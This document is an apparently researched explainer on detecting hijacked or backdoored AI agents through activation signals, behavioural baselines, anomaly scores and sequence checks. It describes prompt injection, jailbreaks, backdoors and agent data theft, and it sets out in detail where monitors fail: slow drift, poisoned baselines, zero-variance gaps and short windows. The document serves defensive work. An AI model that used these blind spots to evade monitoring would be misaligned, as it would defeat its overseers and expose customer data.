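Some researchers look for evidence in the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes as it runs. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) presents a detector that learns what is normal from clean examples only. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers called the hidden state. The detector is based on the idea that the hidden state changes smoothly from layer to layer on ordinary input, but jumps abnormally when an input diverts the model from its task.

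The detector takes the hidden state $h_\ell$ at the last position in the prompt and computes the change from each layer to the next, $\delta_\ell = h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell$. It then measures how far this change is from the changes that clean examples produce:

$$s_\ell = \left\| \frac{\delta_\ell - \mu_\ell}{\sigma_\ell} \right\|_2$$

Here $\mu_\ell$ and $\sigma_\ell$ are the mean and standard deviation of each number in $\delta_\ell$ over the clean examples. Dividing by $\sigma_\ell$ gives most weight to numbers that normally vary little. If a number usually changes by 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, a change of 2.5 is five standard deviations above the mean. If the standard deviation were 1, the same change would be only half a standard deviation above it.

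The detector next puts the scores of all the layers on a common scale, as a vector $z$, and combines them:

$$D = \sqrt{(z - \bar{z})^\top P\,(z - \bar{z})}$$

The vector $\bar{z}$ is the average for clean examples, and the matrix $P$ adjusts for layers whose scores tend to rise and fall together, so that the calculation doesn't count the same evidence twice. Min and colleagues estimated both from 200 clean examples. They scored each example with a version of $P$ fitted to the other 199 and set the alarm threshold at the 90th percentile of those scores, which should give a false positive rate of about 10%. The calculation happens before the model writes its first word and adds less than 0.1% to the running time.

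They tested the detector on four open models with between 7 and 14 billion parameters. The ranges below are across the four models:

| Threat | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text instruction planted in an email or a coding question | 100% | 13–19% |
| Malicious code planted in an email | 100% | 14–15% |
| Malicious code planted in a coding question | 43–100% | 13–19% |
| Jailbreak that tells the model to play an AI without rules | 92–100% | 13–22% |
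| Milder role-play jailbreak | 62–100% | 13–22% |

The detector also worked on most *backdoors*, hidden triggers that an attacker trains into a model to make it misbehave on demand. On two of the models, it missed fewer than 1% of triggered inputs on average. On the other two, it missed an average of 9.4% and 6.8%, largely because of one backdoor in each that also affected the model's answers to inputs without the trigger.

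One score, developed without labelled attacks for training, responds to such different threats, which is encouraging. Attack examples did influence the design, since the researchers compared 16 signals on backdoored inputs to a Llama model and chose the one that separated them best. The planted instructions were also blatant. In the examples that Min and colleagues print, the planted text is labelled as an instruction to the assistant, and one example also tells the model to ignore the user's question. A signature could catch many of these, so the 100% result is little evidence that the method detects disguised instructions.

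Harmful requests without jailbreak wording were harder to detect. The detector flagged only 27% of them on Llama-3-8B, but 92% on the largest model. On smaller models it seems to respond more to strange wording than to harmful purpose. The impostor who politely asks the support agent for a home address would probably go undetected.

The detector needs the model's hidden states, so it suits a company that runs an open model on its own machines, or a provider that monitors the models it hosts. A company that rents a model over the internet normally receives only text. The clean examples also have to resemble the agent's real work, because a general set of instructions and answers didn't transfer to email or coding questions. For the tests with planted instructions, Min and colleagues calibrated the detector on 80 clean examples from the same setting. Those tests used single prompts, but a support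 agent's prompt grows with every tool result, so its clean examples would have to cover the later steps of a session as well as the opening request.

### Content or privacy

Companies differ on whether to read the text of prompts and responses. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a service that reads an agent's OpenTelemetry records and requires the owner to capture prompts and responses. Salesforce's security team doesn't read prompts, because they belong to its customers. Rittinghouse and Huang report that the team's system nevertheless reduces 1.8 million prompts a day to fewer than 30 alerts worth investigating.

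"Metadata" covers different things here and in Zavrak's study, so the results don't necessarily conflict. According to Rittinghouse and Huang, Salesforce's system uses the number of database calls in a session, the proportion of the available data the session retrieves, and how rarely agents touch the fields involved. Of these, Zavrak's classifiers had only the number of calls, which a session's graph could convey only indirectly. The closest substitute was the length of each response, which was capped at 10,000 characters.

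The attacks also differ. RAS-Eval's attacker mostly replaces the contents of calls the agent was going to make anyway, so the number and type of calls barely change. In a bulk theft, by contrast, a planted instruction might make the support agent read 300 customer records, and a count would reveal this without anyone reading them. If the instruction made the agent read one wrong record instead, the count would stay at one, and only the customer number would reveal the problem.

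Salesforce also compares each agent with its own past, so an agent that has never opened the bank details field stands out when it does, even though thousands of other agents open that field every day. Zavrak's test, by contrast, deliberately removed any familiarity with the task.

This evidence doesn't show whether Salesforce's system catches most attacks, because nobody knows how many attacks were among the sessions that raised no alarm. The figure of 30 alerts describes the analysts' workload, and the team was still reviewing past alerts to establish which were correct.

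A company can also get some of the benefit of recording content while limiting who can read it. For production systems where privacy or volume is a concern, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text separately, under its own access controls, and keeping only a reference to it in the span. Analysts could then work from counts and open a session's text when that session triggers an alarm.

A company can also extract a few facts from each call and delete the rest. For the support agent, these might be the number of different customers in a session, whether the recipient's address is on the ticket, and whether the reply contains a home address. Salesforce's system similarly uses labels that mark a field as personal data, rather than the data itself. But somebody has to decide in advance which facts to keep, and a new threat may show up only in the deleted text.

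## How is a baseline of normal agent behaviour established and kept valid?

A security team establishes a baseline by measuring an agent's ordinary work over a period with no known attack. The period has to be long enough to include the agent's rarer tasks, and nobody can be certain that it is free of attacks. To keep the baseline valid, the team measures again as the work changes. A new model or tool can also change the agent's behaviour suddenly.

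### Are agents predictable enough?

A baseline is useful only if normal behaviour stays within a fairly narrow range, and security specialists disagree about whether agents' behaviour does. Salesforce's team thinks agents are more predictable than people. In their March 2026 talk, *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, Rittinghouse and Huang said that an agent has less freedom because a customer builds it for a particular job, and that comparing each agent with its own past behaviour gave substantially fewer false alarms than profiling users alone.

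TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence* takes the opposite view. It was written by a field chief information security officer at Exabeam, which sells behaviour monitoring. The article describes people as working regular hours in the same few applications, whereas an agent may legitimately run at 3 am, contact dozens of services within seconds and choose its own steps. An agent's permissions may also grow, so that one built to look things up later triggers payments.

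The two sides are partly talking about different measurements. When and how fast an agent works reveal little about it, but the data it opens may hardly vary. The support agent could work all night and never open a bank details field. The range of normal behaviour also depends on the kind of agent. Salesforce's customers mostly give their agents a defined job in a business database, whereas a general assistant that fixes code in the morning and books travel in the afternoon has a much wider range.

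Practitioners are also split, at least in a vendor's survey. Abnormal AI surveyed 525 security professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees and published the results in November 2026. It has a commercial interest in the answers because it sells a product that builds a baseline for each agent (Help Net Security, *Abnormal AI extends behavioral security to identities, AI systems, and insider threats*, 2026). In the survey, 46% called themselves "not at all effective" at establishing what is normal for agents (NewsBreak, *New Research from Abnormal AI*), while about two in five rated their organisations very or extremely effective (Help Net Security, *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*). Only about one in seven fell in between, so respondents may have had quite different agents, or different ideas of a baseline, in mind.

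Other answers in the survey are hard to reconcile. IT Brew reports that 87% of respondents described behavioural baselining as mostly or comprehensively in operation at their organisation, yet only about half kept baselines for AI agents, compared with 76.2% for user sign-ins. About 72% said they were better prepared to spot unusual behaviour from non-human identities than from people. This is weak support for Salesforce's view, because non-human identities include not only AI agents but also service accounts that run the same backup every night. All these figures are self-assessments, and none measures whether the baselines detect attacks.

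### Building the baseline

Patricia Titus, a field chief information security officer at Abnormal AI, told IT Brew that companies struggle to define normal behaviour because they don't know which agents they have. She advises them to identify every agent and name an owner, who should help describe its normal work. An owner may know things that a short log doesn't show, for example that the support agent sends hundreds of apologies after a billing failure.

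The inventory also has to separate agents from people. If the support agent works under an employee's login, its 400 sessions a day become part of the employee's profile, making the baselines for both the agent and the employee wrong. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* cites a survey for the security company Aembit in which 68% of organisations couldn't accurately distinguish agent activity from human activity. In a separate Salt Labs survey of more than 380 professionals, only 12.5% said they could consistently trace an agent's complete path from the first instruction to the outcome.

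**Choose what to compare.** Salesforce's system covers more than 12,000 active agents a day and monitors 55,000 customer organisations. It compares activity at three levels. For a support agent, they might work like this:

| Level | Compared with | Example of a departure |
|---|---|---|
| User | What this person normally does | A warehouse worker asks for billing records |
| Agent | What this agent normally does | The agent opens a bank details field for the first time |
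| Organisation | What is normal at this company | Agents at a small firm retrieve 100,000 records in a day |

The system combines the three scores, so a departure at one level counts for less when the others look normal. An auditor who reads many records may stand out against the agent's usual sessions but not against the auditor's own history. The levels aren't independent, so *Behavioral Anomaly Detection for Agents*, a reference page on the method, seems to overstate the case when it calls a departure at all three nearly impossible by chance. The morning after a billing failure, the same 300 harmless reads would raise the user's, the agent's and the company's counts.

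A team can also set a separate baseline for each type of task. Help Net Security points out that a team may need to know what an agent was asked to do before judging its actions. A refund request and a change of address need different tools, so an average over both would describe neither well.

Building a baseline requires choosing which features of the agent's behaviour to measure. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, recommends profiling the mix of tools, the rate of calls, their arguments, the riskiness of retrieved material and the cost. Salesforce divides its features into breadth (how much data a session touches) and depth (how sensitive or unusual that data is). Reading 300 ordinary records would raise the breadth score, and reading one customer's bank details would raise the depth score.

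The Salesforce team abandoned a feature that scored the complexity of database queries. The team had expected data thieves to write complicated queries, but agents write the queries in this system, so the score reflected how a customer had designed an agent more than anyone's intent to steal data. Counts of calls and of access to sensitive fields gave clearer signals for much less work. The team also rewrote the system to use one log table instead of joining several, which cut retraining time to a third.

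It is easy to invent more features. *When AI Agents Go Rogue* (Huang, 2026) describes a proof of concept with more than 30, including query keywords, internet addresses and scores from content filters. For a system in daily use, Rittinghouse and Huang recommended measuring how much each feature helps to predict abuse and keeping the smallest set that works. Measuring this requires some examples of abuse, real or staged.

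The team then collects traces of ordinary work from a clean period. It should leave out known incidents and sessions with unresolved alarms, and it can run its signatures over the rest to remove any attacks they match. Harmless but unusual sessions should stay in, because without them the baseline will be too narrow and the detector will flag legitimate work.

The simplest baseline for a count is its average and a measure of how much it varies. Salesforce's *Forensic Behavioral Analysis*, a guide to finding anomalies in the company's logs, uses the example of a fictional employee, Emma Martin. Her account normally processes about 99 rows of data a day, with a standard deviation of 36. On the day she starts copying data, it processes 4,151 rows, which almost any sensible limit on daily rows would flag.

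The guide's sample code can miss anomalies in very regular agents. It measures distance from the average in standard deviations, but assigns a score of zero when the standard deviation is zero. An agent that had read exactly one record every day could therefore read 4,000 without triggering this check. A minimum standard deviation or a fixed cap on records would fix this.

A team can test the baseline on normal sessions it left out when building it. Suppose the support agent handles 400 sessions a day, and the team leaves out the last five days. If the detector flags 30 of those 2,000 sessions and all are harmless, its false positive rate is 1.5%, or about six false alarms a day. The held-out days should come from the end of the period because the team will use the baseline to judge later work. Random days would give a lower false positive rate if the agent's behaviour were slowly changing.

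This test measures only false alarms, so the team also has to test the detector against attacks. Salesforce planned an exercise in which its own staff attack agents in a controlled environment and the detection team tunes the system until it catches the attacks. The company would let the system stop customers' agents automatically only after that exercise.

Salesforce updates its baseline overnight by adding each day's sessions to a rolling profile, and it scores new sessions against the profile from the day before. In the version Rittinghouse and Huang described, detection took 12 to 24 hours. They hoped to keep the profiles in fast storage and score sessions still in progress.

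Any update can make a detector worse, so a team should compare the new version with the old one before switching. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes a system that compares prompts with examples of normal and deviant work. Users mark its alerts as true or false, and the system uses their answers to propose new examples. It then runs the same evaluation on the old and proposed sets, so that any decline is visible before the switch. A team could test a baseline of tool calls in the same way, using the held-out normal sessions and a few staged attacks.

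### Declaring what is normal

A team can also write a document that defines the baseline from the agent's purpose. Exabeam calls this document a *remit*. It states what an agent may do, which resources it may use and what limits apply. According to Zawya's *Exabeam launches Open Source Praxen to bring agent behavior verification*, Exabeam's free tool Praxen compares the remit with an agent's code, tools, permissions and memory before deployment. A remit for the support agent might allow the four tools, one customer per ticket, and replies only to the address on the ticket.

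The same document can guide monitoring afterwards. In IT Brew's *Telling the difference between an attacker and an internal AI agent*, Brian Golumbeck of the consultancy Optiv recommends stopping an agent that tries to act outside its scope, or asking someone to decide whether to allow the action. This check is much like a signature, but it describes permitted behaviour instead of a known attack, so it can catch a new threat if the threat takes the agent outside its permissions.

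A declared baseline is available on the first day, and an attack during the training period can't alter it. It also exposes excessive access that a learned baseline would accept. If a support agent has read employees' salaries every week since its launch, a learned baseline will treat those reads as normal, but the agent's owner would probably leave them out of a declared one.

The main weakness of using rules as the baseline is that much bad behaviour fits within them. *From Admission to Invariants* (2026) simulates an agent whose behaviour slowly changes. In one scenario, the chain of agents passing a task to one another grew in length from one to five, while the rules allowed ten. In another, the agent moved from mostly safe tools to mostly borderline ones without calling a forbidden one. The simulation shows why permission to use a tool is a poor description of how an agent normally uses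 it, but it doesn't show how often bad behaviour stays within the rules, because the researchers designed both scenarios so that no rule would fire.

Declared and learned baselines can make up for each other's weaknesses. The support agent's owner can forbid it to email outside addresses, and checking that rule requires no statistics. But the owner is unlikely to know in advance how many refund lookups are normal, so the agent's history is a better basis for judging whether 90 in an hour is unusual.

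### A new agent with too little history

Salesforce tells its analysts to expect extra noise for roughly the first 14 days with a new agent. Rittinghouse and Huang recommended writing this into the security team's procedures. Analysts who receive many early alerts without an explanation may stop trusting the system.

Fourteen days is a rule of thumb from one company. *Behavioral Anomaly Detection for Agents* notes that no published study has established the best length for different kinds of agent and workload. The number of sessions probably matters as much as the number of days. If a legitimate action occurs in 1% of sessions, independently of one another, the chance that it never appears in the first $n$ sessions is

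$$0.99^n$$

This chance is about 55% after 60 sessions and falls below 5% only after about 300. An agent that runs 400 sessions a day reaches 300 on its first day, while one that runs four a day has only 56 sessions when the warm-up ends.

Even a busy agent must be observed for long enough to capture work that follows the calendar. According to Salesforce's guide, data activity can be expected to rise at the end of each quarter and fall sharply at weekends. A two-week baseline includes two weekends but often no quarter-end, so the first quarter-end could set off alarms across the company. A team can note such dates in advance and widen the limits for the affected features instead of switching off the alarms.

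Test runs can supply some history before an agent launches. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) proposes running an agent through the same scenarios repeatedly and recording its reasoning steps and tool calls. The spread across runs gives a "baseline variance envelope", the range within which differences count as normal variation. A company could give its support agent 50 old tickets, 20 times each, and have 1,000 traces before the agent serves any customers. Those traces would show how much the agent varies when the task stays the same. They would not cover requests unlike any in the 50 tickets, so the company would need to review the limits once real work begins.

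During the warm-up, the team can also use a baseline from similar agents at the same company. The sample code in Salesforce's guide separates out accounts with less than a minimum number of days of history, which at least avoids computing a standard deviation from three or four values. Until the agent has enough history of its own, detection has to rely mostly on signatures and the agent's remit.

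### An attack in the training period

If an attack is already under way during the period the team assumes is clean, the baseline will include it. *From Noise to Signal* (2026), a study of anomaly detection in login records, uses the term "baseline normalisation" for malicious behaviour that becomes statistically normal to a learned model.

Even a short attack during the training period can badly distort a baseline. Suppose the support agent reads about 100 customer records a day, with a standard deviation of 10, and the team sets its limit three standard deviations above the average, at 130. If someone steals 400 extra records on each of two days in a 14-day training period, the average rises to 157 and the standard deviation to about 140, which puts the limit near 580. The thief could then take another 400 records on any later day without crossing it.

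A baseline built on the median would resist this attack, since two bad days out of 14 leave the median at about 100. It would not help if the theft took place every day, because statistics from the same records would give the team no reason to doubt it. *From Noise to Signal* makes the related point that automated activity can be statistically normal but implausible for a human user, for instance because it never pauses. An agent's activity is better checked against the agent's purpose. For example, a nightly email to the same outside address may appear on every day of the baseline even though no ticket explains it. The owner should therefore review the most common tools, recipients and data fields, as well as the rare ones, before the team accepts the baseline.

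Rolling updates can contaminate the baseline after launch, because each night's update can absorb a little more of a slow attack. In the tool-drift scenario in *From Admission to Invariants*, the share of borderline tool calls rises from 20% to 75%. If that takes 250 steps, the share differs by less than seven percentage points between one 30-step window and the next, which is about two calls out of 30. A detector that compares only neighbouring windows would have trouble telling this from ordinary variation.

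One remedy is to keep an old, reviewed baseline alongside the rolling one. The rolling baseline is better at detecting sudden changes, while the old one shows how much the agent's behaviour has changed overall. The team can also keep any session with an open alarm out of the nightly update until someone has reviewed it. Both remedies require ongoing work. Someone has to review the held sessions, and because legitimate changes also build up against the old baseline, someone has to approve a replacement from time to time.

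### A change of model or tools

Sanna (2025), in *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, tested how well a detector built for one model works on another. Sanna collected 1,198 traces from agents running on six models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick. The agents worked on 100 tasks in research, data analysis, coding and planning. Half of the traces were benign, and half contained simulated attacks that either put malicious examples into the agent's instructions or replaced its tools with compromised versions.

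Sanna computed 51 features for each trace, covering timing, action order, tool use and the size of inputs and outputs. Sanna then trained a random forest on 160 labelled traces from one model and tested it on 40 new traces from each of the six models. There were equal numbers of benign and attacked traces, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Training data | Test data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
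| One model | The same model | 92.7% |
| One model | The other five models | 49.2% |
| Six separate detectors, by majority vote | All six models | 62.8% |
| All six models together | All six models | 89.8% |
| All six models, with the model's identity as a feature | All six models | 90.6% |

The fall from 92.7% to 49.2% is the important result for anyone planning to change models. Sanna prefers to fix this by including the model's identity, but most of the recovery came from training on all six models, which reached 89.8% without it. Adding the identity raised this to 90.6%, a difference of about two traces in a test set of 240. The 90.6% also applies only to models in the training data, so it may not hold for a seventh.

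Timing features varied most between models. For half of them, the standard deviation across the six models was at least 80% of the mean, while none of the features describing the order of actions varied that much. However, the models ran on different companies' hardware, and Sanna acknowledges that the timings may partly reflect the servers. This makes timing even less dependable, since a company could make its baseline inaccurate by moving the same model to a different host. The most stable features weren't enough on their own to separate attacked traces from benign ones.

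Sanna's detectors are supervised classifiers, so the study doesn't directly measure how an anomaly detector's baseline ages. The attacks were also easier to find than they might have been, because Sanna checked that each one moved at least two features more than one standard deviation from the benign average. Behaviour may also change less between successive versions of one model than between the different models the study compares. Sanna's advice to retrain every quarter, and immediately after a major model update, is a reasonable precaution, but the experiment didn't test it. Still, a baseline of benign work relies on the same kinds of feature, so if a new model takes twice as long over each step, every session will look slow.

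When a company plans the change itself, it can measure the effect beforehand. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, recommends replaying a fixed set of requests on the old and new versions. Its drift statistic, $D$, is the probability that a randomly drawn request leads to a different type of outcome on the new version. The types include answering, declining and passing the request to a person. If 18 of 200 replayed tickets have a different type of outcome after an update, the estimate of $D$ is 18/200, or 0.09. *RADE* stresses that a change may be an improvement, and that the statistic misses changes in an answer's content. A security team would also want to compare the tools and data fields used for each ticket.

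An agent's behaviour may also vary between runs when nothing has changed. The team can measure this variation by replaying the tickets twice on the old version. If those two runs differ on 14 of the 200 tickets, 18 differences after an update are little cause for concern.

*Machine Psychometrics* (2026) points out that a model's behaviour can shift while its public name stays the same. A team that gets no notice of such a change has to detect the drift from its records and decide when to retrain its anomaly detector. *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026) describes a similar case in the server software behind a parking service. Processor use stayed between 22% and 52% before an update, but afterwards it often dropped to zero or rose close to 100%. The system recommended retraining only when three different drift detectors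 agreed, which took about 10 minutes. An agent with 20 sessions a day produces far less data than a processor monitor, so waiting for the same agreement could take days.

A serious drawback of automatic retraining is that a hijacked tool also looks like drift. If the support agent's email tool starts contacting a new server, a system that relearns normal behaviour after every change will accept the new server too. To avoid this, *MCPShield* (2026), a defence for agents that use MCP servers, asks a language model to compare a server's recent behaviour with its behaviour in an earlier window and score the difference from 1 to 5. It instructs the model not to treat change alone as malicious and to reserve high scores for behaviour that conflicts with the tool's description or has risky side effects. Under those instructions, an email tool that contacts a new server might be harmless, but one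 that reads stored passwords would not be.

Before retraining, the team should find out what changed and whether somebody authorised it. This is much easier if every trace records the model, instruction and tool versions. The same applies when a job changes. Salesforce's guide suggests resetting a user's baseline when their role changes, or checking their behaviour against what the new role normally involves.

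### Baselines with too little data in each

A separate baseline for every combination of agent, user and task would make each comparison more exact, but each baseline would have little data. Salesforce's figures of 1.8 million prompts and 12,000 agents a day work out to about 150 daily prompts per agent, or 2,100 over a 14-day warm-up. If an average agent has 20 regular users and five kinds of task, each combination would have about 21 prompts, or about three if the baselines were also split by day of the week.

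Broad baselines cause a different kind of error, false alarms, when they group programs that behave differently. *ProvAgent* (Yan, An and colleagues, 2026) studied this trade-off with ordinary computer programs, files and network connections. Earlier detectors put all running programs in one class, even though `cat`, a small utility, mostly reads files and `nginx`, a web server, mostly handles network traffic. *ProvAgent* instead identifies programs by name, which produces too many classes for an ordinary classifier to be practical.

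One solution is to train a single neural network on all the programs. Training moves examples with the same identity closer together in the network's output and pushes those with different identities apart. The system raises an alarm when a program's behaviour resembles another identity more than its own. For a company's agents, an alert might show that a support session looks like the data-export agent's work, which also gives the analyst somewhere to start.

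A simpler option is to group similar agents. Salesforce's guide sorts accounts into normal users, power users, administrators and integration accounts (logins that other software uses). A company could similarly group its agents by task, such as answering customers, writing code or preparing reports, and use the group's baseline for any agent with little history.

A team can also mix a narrow baseline with a broad one and let the amount of data decide the balance. Statisticians call this partial pooling. For the average number of tool calls on one type of ticket, a simple version is

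$$\hat{\mu}_{\text{ticket}} = \frac{n\,\bar{x}_{\text{ticket}} + k\,\bar{x}_{\text{agent}}}{n + k}$$

where $n$ is the number of sessions with that type of ticket, $\bar{x}_{\text{ticket}}$ is their average, $\bar{x}_{\text{agent}}$ is the agent's overall average, and $k$ sets how much weight the overall average gets. Suppose the agent makes four calls per session overall but six on address changes, and $k$ is 40. After 10 address changes the estimate is 4.4 calls, and after 400 it is 5.8. The team can choose $k$ by trying several values and keeping the one that best predicts held-out normal sessions.

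## How does a detector turn a baseline into an alarm?

Anomaly detectors differ mainly in what they compare with the baseline. Some measure how far a count is from its usual value, and others check whether the order of tool calls is new, whether a combination of measurements is rare, or whether a session follows the agent's usual workflow. An attack can get past any of these detectors if it doesn't change the behaviour that detector compares.

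### Distance from the average

The simplest score is the z-score, the distance of a value $x$ from the average $\mu$ in standard deviations $\sigma$:

$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose the support agent reads an average of 12 customer records an hour, with a standard deviation of 4. An hour with 200 records scores (200 − 12)/4 = 47, and an hour with 18 scores 1.5. If the team sets the limit at 3, the detector raises an alarm for any hour with more than 24 records. In Salesforce's example of Emma Martin, the day with 4,151 rows scores 111.

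The limit also determines what the detector misses. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a paper on identifying agents, gives the example of an agent whose response time averages 200 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 15. A limit of three standard deviations allows a difference of up to 45 milliseconds from the average, so a response time of 280 milliseconds triggers an alarm and 230 doesn't. The paper acknowledges that its guarantee stops at this limit.

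The time period matters as much as the limit. If a planted instruction makes the support agent read five extra records an hour, the hourly count rises from 12 to 17, which scores only 1.25. Over an eight-hour day, the extra records add up to 40. If the hours vary independently, the standard deviation of the daily total is about 11, so the same theft scores about 3.5. A team can run both checks, but every additional check can raise false alarms.

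### Many checks on one session

False alarms add up quickly when a detector calculates many scores. If normal scores follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, about 4.55% of them are at least two standard deviations from the average in either direction. Now suppose the detector calculates two independent scores for each event, say the size of the response and the time it took, and flags the event if the larger one reaches 2. The share of normal events it flags is

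$$1 - 0.9545^2 \approx 0.09$$

A session with ten independent events has 20 scores, and the chance that at least one of them reaches the limit is

$$1 - 0.9545^{20} \approx 0.61$$

At 400 harmless sessions a day, that is about 240 false alarms. Raising the limit to 3 cuts the share of flagged sessions to about 5%, or 21 a day, and raising it to about 3.5 would cut the share to 1%. Real events in a session aren't independent, because a long ticket tends to raise several measurements at once, so the actual share would usually be lower than calculated here.

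A team can avoid some of this by combining scores before deciding whether to raise an alarm. Emma Martin's account set off four detectors: one for the number of rows, one for moving from her own contacts to everyone's, one for 11 requests in 58 seconds, and one for opening a type of record she had never used. Salesforce suggests merging such findings into a weighted sum, so an analyst gets one alert with four reasons.

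A detector can also flag only increases, which halves the false alarms if normal scores vary equally in both directions. SecureAuth's *Anomalies*, the documentation for a product that monitors agents and their users, describes detectors that work this way. They work well for detecting theft and runaway spending, but they would miss an attack that made the support agent stop running its identity check, because the number of checks would fall.

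### Skewed data

Counts of agent activity are rarely bell-shaped. Most sessions are small and a few are very large, so a limit based on the normal distribution flags too much. For instance, if the length of tool responses followed an exponential distribution, in which longer responses are steadily rarer, about 1.8% of ordinary responses would be more than three standard deviations above the average. The normal distribution predicts 0.13%, so the team would get almost 14 times as many false alarms as it planned for.

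Large values in the baseline cause the opposite problem and hide later attacks, as in the earlier example of a theft during the training period. A common remedy is to use the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the values from their own median:

$$z_{\text{robust}} = \frac{x - \text{median}}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

The factor 1.4826 makes the score comparable to an ordinary z-score when the data are normal. Suppose the support agent read 9, 10, 11, 12, 12, 13, 14, 15 and 400 records in nine hours. The average is 55 and the standard deviation is 129, so a later hour with 200 records has a z-score of only 1.1. The median is 12 and the MAD is 2, so the same hour has a robust score of 63.

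The MAD is zero if the support agent reads exactly one record in more than half of its sessions. Setting a minimum deviation fixes this, as it does for the ordinary z-score, but a session with two records may then get a very high score. SecureAuth's volume detector, which compares the number of tool calls in an hour with the same hour of the day over the past 60 days, has several safeguards against high but harmless scores. It ignores hours with fewer than 30 calls and requires the count to exceed the 90th percentile of the user's or agent's own history. The limit is a robust score of 3.5 for people and 5 for agents, whose activity varies more.

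The score then determines the alert's severity, which starts at low and becomes medium at 8, high at 20 and critical at 40. The severity drops one level if the value is below the highest in that agent's history. For example, if the support agent made 900 calls in an hour after last year's billing failure, an alert for 800 calls this year would rank one level lower. This is sensible for an agent with occasional busy days, but one extreme day, harmless or not, lowers the severity of later alerts. SecureAuth doesn't report how many attacks these settings catch or how many false alarms they raise.

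A detector with well-chosen limits can still miss threats if the count it applies them to is too broad. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated the logs of a large technology company and found that its detectors missed thefts that appeared only as a large volume of reads in a single log. A separate baseline for each account, database table and hour caught 29 of 39 thefts.

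A deviation score can detect changes only in what it measures, so counts of records and calls won't show that the agent read the wrong customer's record.

### New sequences of actions

Two sessions can contain the same number of calls but in a different order. Sequence methods record which actions normally follow one another and flag combinations that never occurred in the baseline.

Suppose the support agent's baseline contains three pairs of consecutive calls: search–read, read–summarise and summarise–reply. The agent also has a general email tool but has never used it. A new session runs search–read–email–reply. Two of its three pairs, read–email and email–reply, are new, and the alert can list these pairs for the analyst.

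This approach comes from Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*. They studied system calls, the requests a running program makes to the operating system, such as opening or reading a file. They moved a window along a record of normal calls and noted which calls appeared one, two or more places after each call. In their worked example, which looks up to three places ahead, changing one call in a normal sequence of eight produces four mismatches out of a possible 18, or 22%.

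They tested the idea mainly on sendmail, a program that delivers email. They wrote 112 messages to cover as many kinds of normal use as possible, which generated more than 1.5 million system calls. With a window of six calls, the resulting database had only about 1,500 entries, and almost no new patterns appeared after the first 3,000 calls. They then compared other activity with a program's own database:

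| Activity | Mismatches (window of six) |
|---|---|
| Ten runs of other programs, compared with sendmail | 5–32% |
| Four successful attacks, three on sendmail and one on a printing program | 0.3–4.2% |
| Two failed attacks on sendmail | 0.4% and 1.7% |
| Mail stuck in a forwarding loop | 1.8% |

Every attack produced some mismatches, although the detector had no description of any attack. However, the forwarding loop, which is a fault and not an attack, produced more mismatches than two of the four successful attacks, so a threshold low enough to catch all four would also flag the loop. Forrest and colleagues didn't choose a threshold and hadn't yet tried the method on a mail server in daily use, so these results don't include a false positive rate.

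Forrest and colleagues expected stable patterns partly because a program's code is fixed, so the method may work less well for agents. Agents also produce far less data. A typical support session has four tool calls, while a message in their study generated about 13,000 system calls on average.

### How long a sequence to check

Short windows miss some new combinations. For example, the support agent might handle two kinds of ticket. When a customer wants to confirm an address, it runs verify–read–reply, in which verify checks the customer's identity. For other questions, it runs search–read–summarise–reply. Then a session runs search–read–reply and sends out an address without the identity check. Both pairs of calls in that session are already in the baseline, so a detector that compares pairs misses it, while one that compares three calls at a time flags it.

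Tan and Maxion (2002), in *Why 6?*, showed that this limit is strict for detectors that look for exact matches. They inserted new sequences of two to nine symbols into artificial data. Each sequence was new only as a whole, because all its shorter parts had already occurred. The exact-match detector, tested with windows of two to 15 symbols, found a new sequence only when the window was at least as long as the sequence. This also explained why a later version of Forrest and colleagues' detector seemed to need a window of at least six calls. One of the recorded sendmail attacks contained no new sequence shorter than six calls, so that minimum was specific to the data.

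Longer windows need much more normal data. An agent with 34 tools, the number in the RAS-Eval benchmark, has 1,156 possible pairs of calls but about 1.5 billion possible sequences of six. The agent will use very few of them, but it will keep producing harmless sequences that the baseline lacks.

A detector can partly avoid this trade-off by recording how often each step follows another, not just whether it ever has. Tan and Maxion also tested a detector that estimates the probability of the next symbol from the ones before it. It found all the inserted sequences at every window length, though the researchers had built those sequences from rare fragments, which suit a probability-based method. If 3% of the support agent's reads lead straight to a reply, one such step is unremarkable. Three in one session have a probability of about 0.00003 if the steps are independent, which might justify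 an alarm.

New tools are a problem for any method that relies on tool names, because every sequence containing a new tool is new. Abbasi and colleagues measured a similar effect in a supervised classifier that uses the sequence of tool names along with the session's general features. They hid a growing share of the names to simulate unfamiliar tools. The classifier flagged 4.5% of sessions that weren't hijacked when every tool was familiar, and 73.7% when none was. Training it with some names randomly hidden kept the false positive rate between 5.3% and 7.0%. A list of known tool pairs can't be trained this way, so a team that adds a tool should collect some normal sessions with it before trusting alarms about the order in which it is called.

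Sequence methods also ignore repetition unless they count it. If a customer with two accounts once led the agent to read two records in a row, read–read is a known pair, so 300 reads in a row contain no new pair. These methods ignore arguments too, just as Forrest and colleagues ignored the parameters of system calls. Forrest and colleagues expected to miss an intruder who uses another person's account, since that intruder runs ordinary programs in an ordinary way.

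### Several measurements at once

Some sessions are unusual only in how their measurements combine. Suppose the support agent reads about 12 records and sends about 12 replies an hour, each with a standard deviation of 4, and the two counts rise and fall together with a correlation of 0.9. An hour with 20 records and 20 replies is just busy, but one with 20 records and four replies is much stranger because the agent read a lot of data and answered few customers. In both hours, each count is two standard deviations from its average, so separate z-scores don't distinguish them.

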